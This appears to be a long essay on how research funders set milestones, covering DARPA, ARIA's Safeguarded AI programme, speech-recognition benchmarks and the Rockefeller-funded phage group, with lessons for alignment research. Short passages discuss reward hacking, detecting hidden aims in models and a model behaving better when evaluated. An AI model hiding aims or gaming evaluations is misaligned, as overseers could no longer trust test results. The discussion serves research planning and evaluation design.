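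Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, refused to continue without support from the Air Force, the only organisation that could turn a prototype into a weapon. The Air Force expected a stealthy aircraft to perform badly in other ways and had its own projects to protect. It agreed to support the project after the Pentagon promised not to take the money from existing programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. Lockheed won the contract in 1976, its prototypes flew successfully in 1977, and it delivered the first F-117A stealth fighter in 1981.

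DARPA's stealth aircraft programme is probably the best case for managing research by milestones. The idea was radical, but radar could measure whether it was working, and the Air Force, which would have to use the aircraft, had agreed in advance to take part. The timing was also good. New radar-absorbing materials had appeared, and NASA had developed computer controls that could keep aircraft with unstable shapes in the air. Ten years earlier, the same milestones might have produced only failed prototypes.

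### Spintronics

Stuart Wolf ran a materials research branch at the Naval Research Laboratory and kept that job part-time when he joined DARPA in 1993. Researchers in France and Germany had found that the electrical resistance of certain stacks of very thin magnetic layers changes sharply in a magnetic field. Wolf began with this effect and had to find out what engineers could make with it.

Wolf started with $5 million, which he called a "super-seedling", and a group that included IBM, Motorola and Cornell University. He left out sensors for hard drives because IBM was already developing them. The seedling led to other magnetic sensors and to a memory chip that keeps its contents when the power goes off. By then Wolf could give the military a comparison it understood. One of its existing magnetic memories held 128 kilobits, weighed 40 pounds and cost $250,000. He proposed to replace it with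 a chip that held far more and cost around $1,000.

The programme lasted ten years. In the first year DARPA paid 80% of the cost and companies paid 20%. The companies' share then rose to 30%, 40% and 50%, and by the end they paid most of the cost. This gave Wolf a kind of milestone that did not depend on predicting what the research would find, because a company could stop paying if it saw no future in the work. An alignment manager could also ask AI companies to pay a rising share of the cost of a safety tool. Their payments would be weaker evidence, because a company might pay for a tool that makes its models look safe even if the tool finds nothing.

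Wolf is DARPA's best example of an exploratory manager, but the agency repeatedly waived its most famous rule, the limit on managers' terms, to keep him. He stayed for twelve years, three times the normal term, under successive directors. He used the results of one programme to design the next, and moved from magnetic memory to semiconductors that use electron spin and then to quantum computing.

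### How managers fail

Ranka estimates that five or ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass their results on to users. DARPA doesn't regard all the rest as failures. In 2010 and 2011 it tested an unmanned glider designed to fly at twenty times the speed of sound, and both flights ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty. DARPA still named the programme's manager its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. Ranka blames no one when a problem turns out to be too hard, but thinks a manager fails by misunderstanding the problem, choosing poor goals and metrics, or not looking for ways to reduce the risks.

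This is a sensible way to judge people in an uncertain field, because it is based on what they could have known. But it also makes almost anything easy to excuse, so reviewers have to be able to tell a hard problem from a badly chosen one. It helps that DARPA's directors have usually managed programmes there themselves.

Elliott describes several ways a manager can go wrong, including asking the wrong question and asking the right one at the wrong time. Over four years, he spent $10 million to $12 million on software to extract causal relationships from documents. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of the system with one trained further for the task. On the first attempt, it worked as well as the original, and in some cases a lot better. The original plan had been reasonable, but he had not foreseen how quickly the rest of the field would move.

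His other mistakes were more ordinary. He took on too many programmes, at one point running eight with fourteen technologies to hand over to users, and some of the work began to slip. He also learned later than he would have liked that much of the job was getting people to work together. DARPA has traditionally hired managers for their ambition, their ideas and their ability to explain them, and has paid little attention to whether they have managed anyone before.

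### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to build intelligent machines. It included a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Planners set dates for these and worked backwards to determine when computer vision, speech recognition and faster chips would have to be ready. Engineers plan bridges this way, but nobody yet knew how to make a computer see reliably.

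In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman report that the vehicle could follow a road, but changes in light and shadow confused its vision system. It could tell the paved road from the dirt beside it until other vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. A team that has to give a demonstration in such conditions has a strong incentive to adjust its software to that stretch of road at that time of day, which is another example of Goodhart's law. DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s.

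The milestones were clear, since anyone could see whether the vehicle stayed on the road, but they depended on a scientific advance that the planners had scheduled as if they knew when it would arrive. The initiative did better where the components were closer to ready. It needed faster networks, so DARPA started a programme on optical electronics in 1984. Later programmes built on that one to send many colours of light down one fibre, which greatly increased how much data the fibre could carry.

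DARPA's support for AI has come in waves, and Cheney and Van Atta note that researchers suffer when support stops. In a later wave, from 2002 to 2009, DARPA aimed to build a software assistant that could do things like schedule meetings. The director, Tony Tether, rejected the first plan, which combined every branch of AI, and told the team to concentrate on learning. The researchers then compared the system's performance with and without learning. The project led to Siri, which Apple later bought.

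Such a comparison is useful when nobody knows what final success looks like, because it only has to show whether one component helps. An alignment team could have people look for flaws in a set of model organisms and give half of the people a new tool. The result would show whether the tool was worth using, though not whether the models were safe. DARPA's speech programmes went further and got a whole field to accept a common test.

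### Do managers choose better than reviewers?

DARPA likes to tell stories about managers who ignored the experts. When one manager, Slusarczuk, asked for proposals on displays, reviewers from the armed forces picked three technologies they were already involved with and rejected a Texas Instruments proposal to make pictures with tiny moving mirrors. Slusarczuk funded it anyway, and the mirrors ended up in 80% of cinemas. Another story is about an engineer who promised armour that would make vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The agency's experts thought a twofold improvement was probably the limit, but DARPA funded the work, which produced a tenfold improvement.

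Managers can also miss good ideas. In 1978 the engineer Abraham Karem proposed a drone that could stay in the air for days, but the programme manager he approached wasn't interested. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, overruled the manager and paid for the drone from his own office's funds. Karem's designs eventually led to the Predator, which American forces have used extensively. These examples are all successes, which fits Cheney and Van Atta's warning that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures.

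Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied managers' choices more systematically at ARPA-E, an American agency that applies DARPA's methods to energy. Their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, uses the agency's internal records to compare the proposals managers chose with those they would have chosen by following reviewers' scores alone. Managers tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially when at least one reviewer thought very highly of them.

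For example, suppose four reviewers score two proposals out of five. One gets 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the other gets 5, 5, 2 and 2. An agency that goes by the average will fund the first, with 4.0 against 3.5, while the managers in this study would be more inclined to fund the second. In alignment, where respected researchers can disagree about whether a whole type of work matters, such an agency would reject many proposals like the second. But the managers' preference shows only that they take different risks from reviewers. To find out whether they take better ones, someone would have to compare the results of the projects they chose with those of the projects they passed over.

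How well discretion works also depends on the manager who has it. Stefanie Tompkins, who ran DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, says that about 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing" and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. Managers start on a two-year contract, so DARPA can let the others go fairly soon. An alignment organisation with three research managers and no fixed terms lacks this protection.

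### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has applied this model to alignment. Its programme directors do much the same job as DARPA's managers. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) states that they usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, used to run a programme at DARPA.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and mathematician known as davidad, designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. He started from a weakness in how developers test models. They give a model a set of questions, or ask skilled people to make it misbehave, and release it unless they find a serious enough problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that developers learn a lot when they find a problem this way, but very little about the questions they didn't ask when they find none. He wanted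 a mathematical guarantee that covered every plausible situation.

His proposed "gatekeeper" would work in three steps. AI systems would first help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise safety requirement. The requirement might be that the AI controlling the grid has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Next, developers would train the controller in a way that made it easier to prove things about its behaviour. Other AI systems would then search for a proof that the controller met the requirement, and the controller would go into use only if a simple program that people could trust verified the proof.

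Dalrymple divided the work into three parts, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. This is a good way to set milestones for an unproven idea, because each part has to convince a particular kind of doubter.

| Part of the 2024 plan | Claim it was supposed to refute | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, the language and software for models and proofs | Nobody can specify formally what "safe" means in the real world | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
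| Machine learning | An AI system that provably met such a specification would cost too much to compete | ARIA cancelled it before awarding the main grant |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them | ARIA shifted its main focus to cybersecurity |

ARIA (2025) invited applications for an £18 million grant for one organisation to do the machine-learning work. The deadline was 1 October, and ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. But every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities the programme needed without the programme's help. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues, Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology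 officer, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple had not realised that he could, and the chief executive at the time agreed to stop in a single call.

This mistake cost Elliott up to $12 million, but Dalrymple noticed it before he had spent the £18 million. Several teams had already worked for months on proposals for the cancelled grant. But a manager who felt bound by the published plan would probably have picked the best applicant and then watched AI companies overtake them. Dalrymple's decision was reasonable, but he based it on a forecast of other people's progress, so the programme never tested the second claim.

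ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in areas like power grids, which it had hoped would demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had planned the round on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but this turned out to be wrong. Projects from the first round continued. In spring 2026, after almost three years, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

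In May 2026 Ammann published a new plan, which runs until the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes. AI has progressed quickly, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to tooling, and countries have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI systems write and prove correct. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

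The new goal is much easier to judge. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, and Dalrymple points out that an AI system will find a checker harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. People still have to specify what to prove. A firewall that provably blocks every attack on a list doesn't protect against attacks missing from the list. Ammann expects specifications to become the part people most need to check, and has assigned one branch of the tooling work to help them do so.

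The programme has also moved some way from its original problem. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to show how people could safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves. The 2026 plan relies on AI agents to do much of the work, and Ammann acknowledges that their contribution depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the plan's open questions is whether to assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. Dalrymple and Ammann had good reasons for each change, but the programme's milestones are clearer now partly because it leaves that question to other alignment researchers.

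## Speech recognition: how a research funder created an agreed test

In 1969 speech recognition had no measure of progress that people in the field trusted, but by the 1990s it had one that most of them used. DARPA brought this about on its second attempt. In its first, it set clear numerical targets, but people could not agree on whether anyone had met them.

### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, attacked the field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He thought a machine could type out whatever people said only if it knew the language about as well as a native speaker. An article with the same title as the letter (Furui, 2015) summarises one of Pierce's examples. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because they guess most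 of what they don't hear.

Pierce also criticised how researchers worked. He argued that they had spent a great deal of time and money without learning anything basic or certain, and that their experiments had given them only experience. He suggested that the work was sold dishonestly: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." He accepted that machines could recognise about 95% of a small vocabulary from a few speakers, but saw no economic use for that.

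Language technology researchers mostly showed their work in demonstrations. One veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembers the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" A demonstration proves that a machine can do something once, but it doesn't show how well the machine would do on sentences the demonstrator didn't choose.

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Pierce had good reason to distrust the demonstrations, but this was a weaker reason to stop the research, because researchers may be making progress that they cannot show.

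### The Speech Understanding Research programme

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce had chaired. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow the programme with another five-year project.

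Harpy, a system from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the targets. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares Harpy's results with the targets.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Subject | One restricted task | Retrieving documents |
| Errors in meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing needed | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | Roughly a tenth of that |

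Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He gave much of the credit to building a series of throwaway systems instead of working towards a single carefully designed one. In each system, his group neglected some parts of the problem to learn about others.

But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the start on the details of the testing, which could change the results a great deal. Hearsay-II, the group's other main system, made errors in meaning 16% of the time with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one, using the same 1,011-word vocabulary. The group had tested it on about 100 sentences from its own training data. Harpy used sound templates made for each speaker. When the group tested it on strings of digits with one set of templates for everyone, the error rate rose from 2% to 7%, and to as much as 11% over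 the telephone. People who thought Harpy had succeeded and people who thought it could not really cope with ordinary speech could both cite accurate figures.

DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years. Some of its managers believed the research had missed its objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, who had once run the computing office, thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a device impressive enough to save it. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. The milestones did get a working system built, but they failed as a way of judging it because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as passing.

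The test also failed to pick out the programme's most important idea, and a manager who backed only the 1976 winner would have passed it over. The idea was to treat speech as a problem in probability. An earlier Carnegie Mellon system, James Baker's Dragon, used a technique called a hidden Markov model to work out which sequence of words was most likely to have produced the sounds. Dragon made fewer errors than the group's first system but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy used Dragon's network of possible sentences but not its probabilities. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked with him on the approach, moved to IBM, where a computer needed about an hour to decode one sentence. Their statistical approach later became the basis of the leading commercial products.

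### The common task method

By the early 1980s, grand promises had damaged the credibility of AI research. Kenneth Church, a graduate student during the boom, writes in Church and Hestness (2019), *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, that researchers would declare the problems in their last proposal solved and ask for money to attack something harder. When Church wanted to work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this was solved, along with everything else in syntax.

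Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by building the programme around evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time. DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tasks and the scoring in advance, which they had failed to do in 1971. Every team received the same transcribed recordings for developing its system. The National Bureau of Standards, a government agency with no system in the contest, regularly tested the systems on recordings whose transcripts the teams had not seen. It scored all the results by the same published rule, and the teams then compared their methods openly.

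Each part made one kind of self-deception harder. A team could not get a better score by choosing easier recordings or by training on the answers. If it did well, its rivals could find out how and try the same method on the same data.

The idea was not entirely Wayne's. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also credits Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwriting. But DARPA had the authority and the money to make a whole field work this way.

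The main score was the word error rate. To calculate it, a program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript so that they differ as little as possible. It then counts wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions), and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Correct transcript | the | ship | left | the | harbour | before | dawn | on | | Friday | morning |
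|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's output | the | ships | left | | harbour | before | dawn | on | a | Friday | morning |

The system wrote "ships" for "ship", left out a "the" and added an "a". That makes three errors against a correct transcript of ten words, so the word error rate is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough extra words.

This is a crude measure, because dropping "not" from an order counts the same as dropping "the". But nobody has to decide whether the machine has understood anything, which was one of the difficulties with the 1971 target for errors in meaning. A computer can also calculate the score in moments, as often as researchers like.

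### What happened to the error rates

As systems improved, DARPA made the tests harder. After about five years it replaced its first main collection of recordings with one designed for unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. Researchers also began testing on Switchboard, a collection of ordinary telephone conversations. In the mid-1990s, systems still got roughly four in ten words wrong on such calls. In 2016 and 2017, companies reported matching human transcribers, whose error rate they put at 5.1% to 5.9%. By 2022 the best published result was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

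The last few points are less impressive than they look. The standard Switchboard test dates from 2000, so its answers had been available for years. The researchers who reported 4.3% acknowledged that they had tuned settings on the test set, that most of its speakers also appeared in the training data, and that the estimated human error rate might be too high. The original evaluation also let research systems use the official division of each call into segments, which can produce better scores than ordinary use would. These problems cast little doubt on the fall from about 40%, but they make the comparison with people unreliable.

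Church and Hestness relay an explanation of the method's success from Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written about its history. He argues that funders could start paying because the projects were proof against glamour and deceit, a reply to Pierce in his own words, and could continue because they saw progress over time. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA money also joined, since taking part had become valuable in itself. The National Research Council adds that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products.

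It is harder to say how much of the improvement the method caused. Computers became enormously faster over the same decades, and a recogniser that took an hour over each sentence would not have been useful however the research was organised. IBM was also developing statistical methods before Wayne's programme began. The method's effect on feedback is easier to believe, because it changed researchers' daily work. Staff at Bell Labs waited a year for a merit review and learned little from it, while a speech researcher could try an idea in the morning and know by lunch whether it had reduced the errors.

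### What the method may have cost

Wayne's plan met resistance from both sides. Some people in the Defense Department, which was supposed to use the technology, thought measuring a hopeless project would not make it less hopeless. They said you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers complained that the plan was like being back in first grade, with somebody telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over.

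A more serious complaint is that frequent tests favour small improvements to whatever already works. Suppose the standard method has an error rate of 20% and a new one starts at 30%. A team that switches will do worse at the next evaluation, and probably at the one after that, even if the new method would eventually reach 5%. Veterans interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered earlier DARPA grants as "patient money", with no required results. One contrasted this with the agency under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Some interviewees thought this culture had kept neural networks from getting support until about 2011. The National Research Council also suggested that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried.

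Church and Hestness favour evaluation, but they worry that the research literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard", in which a paper needs better numbers but no explanation of why its method works. They also describe what they call Godfrey's gap, after their colleague Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better on standard academic tests than on the tasks their sponsors cared about. One cause is that researchers usually draw the training and test recordings from the same source, whereas real users talk about new subjects.

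Their answer is to improve the tests rather than abandon them, because they remember when reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to others, and personalities mattered more than facts. A common test let outsiders with good scores get past such reviewers. Neural networks eventually won over many sceptics this way, by beating established methods on shared tests. Their success suggests that a common test doesn't shut out new ideas permanently, though it may still delay them. A funder could reduce any delay by exempting a few projects from the test for several years, but it would need another way to choose them.

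### The conditions that alignment lacks

The method depended above all on people being able to say what a correct transcript is. They never agreed perfectly, but human transcribers' error rate of about 5% hardly mattered while machines got 40% of words wrong. Once machines also reached 5%, the scores could no longer distinguish a machine's mistake from a difference of opinion between people. Church and Hestness think this problem has held back automatic labelling of nouns and verbs for decades.

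A field can manage without a single correct answer. Any sentence has many good translations, so machine translation researchers adopted BLEU, a score published in 2002 that compares the machine's version with several human ones. Its designers checked that it agreed with human ratings. Other researchers then tuned translation systems automatically to raise their BLEU scores. The damage from Goodhart's law should have been greatest here, but Church and Hestness were surprised at how well the tuning worked. However, people who knew both languages could always spot bad translations by reading them.

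The team working on reward hacking could recreate most of these conditions. People can usually read a piece of code and say whether it cheats. An outside body could write new tasks, keep them secret, and run several teams' methods on the same model. It would need many more than 100 tasks, because with 100, chance typically moves a score of 88% by about three points. With 10,000 separate tasks, that would fall to about a third of a point, so researchers could detect the small gains that speech researchers built on.

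The pair with a definition of hidden aims have no equivalent of the correct transcript unless someone plants the aims, as in Anthropic's benchmarks for alignment audits. A model that hides an aim may also have a reason to behave better during an evaluation, which a speech recogniser does not. When DARPA moved to harder recordings, people could still write out what the speakers had said, but they may not be able to supply reliable answers for testing much more capable AI systems.

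Alignment also has no funder in DARPA's position. AI companies pay for much of the research and control the most capable models, so an outside funder would need their cooperation to make everyone take the same test.

The manager can still avoid the mistake of 1971. Before the pair build their detector, they and the manager can write down how specific a correct answer has to be and how many false alarms are acceptable. If the detector then finds nine of ten planted aims, they won't have to argue about whether it passed.

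## The Rockefeller Foundation and the phage group in early molecular biology

In the 1930s, nobody could have set a common test for molecular biology, which explains life through molecules such as proteins and DNA. DARPA could set one for speech researchers because everyone already knew what a correct transcript was. Molecular biology had no departments, and no name until Warren Weaver coined one in 1938. Weaver ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division and paid scientists to bring methods from physics into biology. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, got a small group of researchers to study the same few viruses and told them bluntly when he didn't believe their results.

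### Weaver's bet

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments, and let them decide what to study. The trustees were afraid of seeming to dictate the course of science. *The management of science* (Robert Kohler, 1976) reports that one Rockefeller board gave the natural sciences $16 million between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research. But American universities were outgrowing the foundation's fixed income. The foundation could no longer influence all of science, so after 1928 it began to concentrate on chosen fields.

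Weaver arrived at the foundation in 1932 from the University of Wisconsin, where he had been an old-school physicist who expected quantum mechanics to be a passing fashion. By then he thought the future of physical science lay in applying it to biology. Physicists and chemists had learned to weigh, track and photograph molecules, and biologists had hardly begun to use these techniques. Applying physical science to biology was not a new idea, and biologists who had tried it knew how hard it was. Being an outsider helped Weaver, because he thought about problems and did not much care which department worked on them.

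He had also wanted to support mathematics, chemistry and the earth sciences, but because of the Depression the foundation's president cut almost everything except biology. Kohler thinks the cuts helped, because they left a coherent programme around one theme. Public opinion also favoured biology, since some people blamed physics and its machines for unemployment.

Weaver promoted the programme with promises that now look bad. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might one day breed "superior men", and whether science could make human behaviour rational. David Edsall, a trustee and dean of Harvard Medical School, expected only that knowledge would accumulate slowly and might become very important in a few decades. Edsall's forecast was much better. The foundation had backed a good field partly for bad reasons, which should make anyone careful about judging a research manager by how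 a project turned out.

### Finding people and sizing grants

At first Weaver relied on outside committees to recommend people, but as he gained confidence, he went looking for them himself. His office diary (Weaver, 1937), arranged by interview and visit, records his tours of American universities to assess their work in experimental biology. Officers could be frank in these diaries, which the foundation's archive opens only twenty years after the last entry. Weaver also proposed confidential-style surveys of whole fields. For biochemistry he wanted overlapping surveys by a biochemist and an organic chemist, presumably because each would see weaknesses that the other missed.

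The foundation's officers also kept track of people it had supported. Delbrück said in a Caltech interview that a man from the foundation's Paris office called on him in Germany to see what former Rockefeller fellows were doing. Delbrück was still a physicist but happened to be reading a book on population genetics, which an application form would not have asked about. The conversation led to a second fellowship, which took him to California in 1937.

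Weaver preferred project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Trustees complained that very small grants scattered the foundation's money, and in the early 1930s they would not approve large ones. A project grant was also specific enough for Weaver to influence the plan discreetly before he approved it, and the three-year term gave him a natural point to review the work. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

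Many of these projects combined a new physical technique with an old biological question. Theodor Svedberg in Sweden developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins proteins fast enough to separate them by size. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh in Copenhagen used radioactive atoms to follow substances through the body, and a group at Columbia University did similar work with heavy water. William Astbury used X-rays to study the structure of large molecules. Max Perutz later used the same method to study a single protein for more than twenty years.

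In comparing fields, Weaver preferred those that had already had some success and had obvious room for more. Nutrition was important, but government and drug companies were paying for it. Experimental embryology was healthy and could stay small until techniques improved. Biophysics had no departments and few jobs, so able young physicists hesitated to enter it. In 1938 the foundation was unwilling to build the field from nothing, and Weaver recommended it to another foundation with "faith and patience".

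He was bolder in choosing whom to fund. He gave almost nothing to the older leaders of American biochemistry, because he thought outsiders were doing the best work in their field. Most of the "biochemists" he funded were chemists, physicists, physiologists or mathematicians.

### The dispute over Weaver's influence

Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, thought the whole approach was a mistake. He warned that scientists would choose topics to get grants, and suspected Weaver had approved some projects because they fitted the scheme rather than because they were feasible. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who had designed the new policy, acknowledged the danger. If a foundation announced an interest in a subject, he wrote, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. This is close to Goodhart's law, except that applicants adapt to the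 funder's stated interests instead of a score.

In 1936 Weaver admitted that much of his money had bought more research without changing its nature or quality. He wanted to be judged on research that would not have happened without the programme, and he thought its success by that standard was still mostly potential. Four years into the programme, he could not tell whose work would prove right. He listed among his best examples both Linus Pauling, who went on to work out one of the basic structures in proteins, and Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong.

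Historians have argued about how much he achieved. Kohler credits him with changing biochemistry in particular. In the late 1930s a new generation of researchers emerged who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them came from the Rockefeller programme. Lily Kay goes further in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), attributing the rise of American molecular biology to systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors to direct biology towards a shared vision of science and society.

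Pnina Abir-Am had challenged this kind of account in 1982. According to *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller* (García Deister, 2011), she accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but argued that this did not make it important in creating the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. The foundation had moved techniques from physics into biology, which she called colonisation, and had hurried biologists towards studying molecules. She thought its contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real, and that Weaver's judgement was often conservative.

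Four scholars published replies. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation not only bought equipment but also selected problems and experimental systems, and so changed what counted as an explanation in biology. John Fuerst similarly held that physics helped define the new field's problems as well as supplying its tools. García Deister doubts that anyone defined the problems so clearly in advance. Her example is François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Historians often describe it as solving a fundamental problem that the field had set out to address, but scientists had kept reformulating that problem as they worked.

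The evidence favors Abir-Am's opponents on biochemistry, where Kohler can point to particular people and the techniques they learned. Her case is stronger for the discipline as a whole, since governments paid for far more science after the war and several other groups shaped the field. The charge of conservatism fits Weaver's choice of fields, especially his refusal to build up biophysics, but it hardly fits his decision to pass over the most senior people in biochemistry.

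Weaver's test is also harder to apply than it looks. Suppose ten of his projects succeed, but other funders would have paid for eight of them anyway. He has changed the outcome of two, but his annual report will still list ten. Somebody would have to follow the scientists he turned down to find out which two.

### The phage treaty

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück first saw them at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where the biologist Emory Ellis showed him the clear spots they leave on a layer of bacteria, each made by the descendants of a single virus. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Ellis remembered Delbrück's first comment as "I don't believe it". The experiments were quick and needed only simple equipment. One virus could enter a bacterium and produce some 200 copies in half an hour. If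 Delbrück could explain how, he would be much closer to explaining how genes copy themselves.

At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was also working on phages, and they did experiments together the next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Luria later said they were probably the only two people interested in phages from that point of view.

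Other people were studying phages for other reasons, but most used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory reported 200 copies per cell and another reported 80, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the viruses were different. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

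He then trained people to use them. In 1945 he organised a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, which ran every year for 26 years. The first students had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The course drew young biologists as well as eminent physicists such as Leo Szilard, who took it in 1947. Of about 130 students on the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is an impressive share, although people who chose a summer course on viruses were already more likely than most to make a career of studying them.

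The course taught techniques and, less formally, taste. In its annual report, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) suggested that students had often learned there "what was important to do" and had gone home to do it. The laboratory also asked whether its current courses were still worth running or whether it should try something more adventurous.

### "I don't believe a word of it"

Delbrück gave feedback immediately and in person. He often replied to a new result or hypothesis with "I don't believe a word of it", a phrase that became famous among his colleagues. In 1949 much of the group came to Caltech, where he had become a professor, and met for seminars several times a week. He dominated the seminars by insisting that results fit logically into some attractive hypothesis.

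His criticism could easily have silenced people. The National Academy of Sciences memoir says that strangers often took his manner for arrogance, but that colleagues respected his criticism and coveted his rare praise. His generosity in other ways probably helped. He insisted that everyone call him Max, had no patience with people who kept their work to themselves, and spent his summers alongside the researchers he criticised. The group was also small enough for him to know everyone's work in detail; his first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people.

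Researchers could respond to his disbelief by asking what would change his mind, which they could not do with the annual ranking at Bell Labs. In a field without a benchmark, that is often the most useful question to ask a critic. The group's best answer to a disbeliever came from Delbrück and Luria themselves, a year before the treaty.

### The fluctuation experiment

When researchers add phages to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the culture usually clears within hours as the bacteria die. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. Biologists had disagreed since the 1920s about how these survivors became resistant. Some thought contact with the virus made them resistant, while others thought they had already mutated by chance before the virus was added.

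Testing single bacteria couldn't settle this, because the only test for resistance was exposure to the virus, and both theories predicted that a survivor's offspring would be resistant too. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, describe how they first tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria as a culture grew. The results varied so much from day to day that they seemed impossible to reproduce. Eventually the two realised that they should be measuring the variation itself.

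Suppose five cultures each start with one bacterium and double ten times, to 1,024. The researcher then adds the virus and counts the survivors. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so the five counts should be fairly similar. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the count depends on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates after five doublings doubles five more times and leaves 32 resistant descendants, while one that mutates after nine leaves only two.

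| Culture | Survivors if the virus causes resistance | Time of mutation, if mutation causes it | Survivors if mutation causes resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | None | 0 |
| B | 13 | After 9 doublings | 2 |
| C | 9 | None | 0 |
| D | 14 | After 5 doublings | 32 |
| E | 8 | After 6 doublings | 16 |
| Average | 10 | | 10 |
| Variance | 11.5 | | 196 |

The averages are the same under both theories, so distinguishing them requires the variance, which measures how widely the counts are spread. It is the average squared distance of the counts from their mean, with a small correction for the number of cultures. The variance should be about equal to the average if the virus causes resistance, but much larger if mutation does, because an occasional early mutation produces a huge number of survivors. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine that usually pays very little and sometimes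 hits the jackpot.

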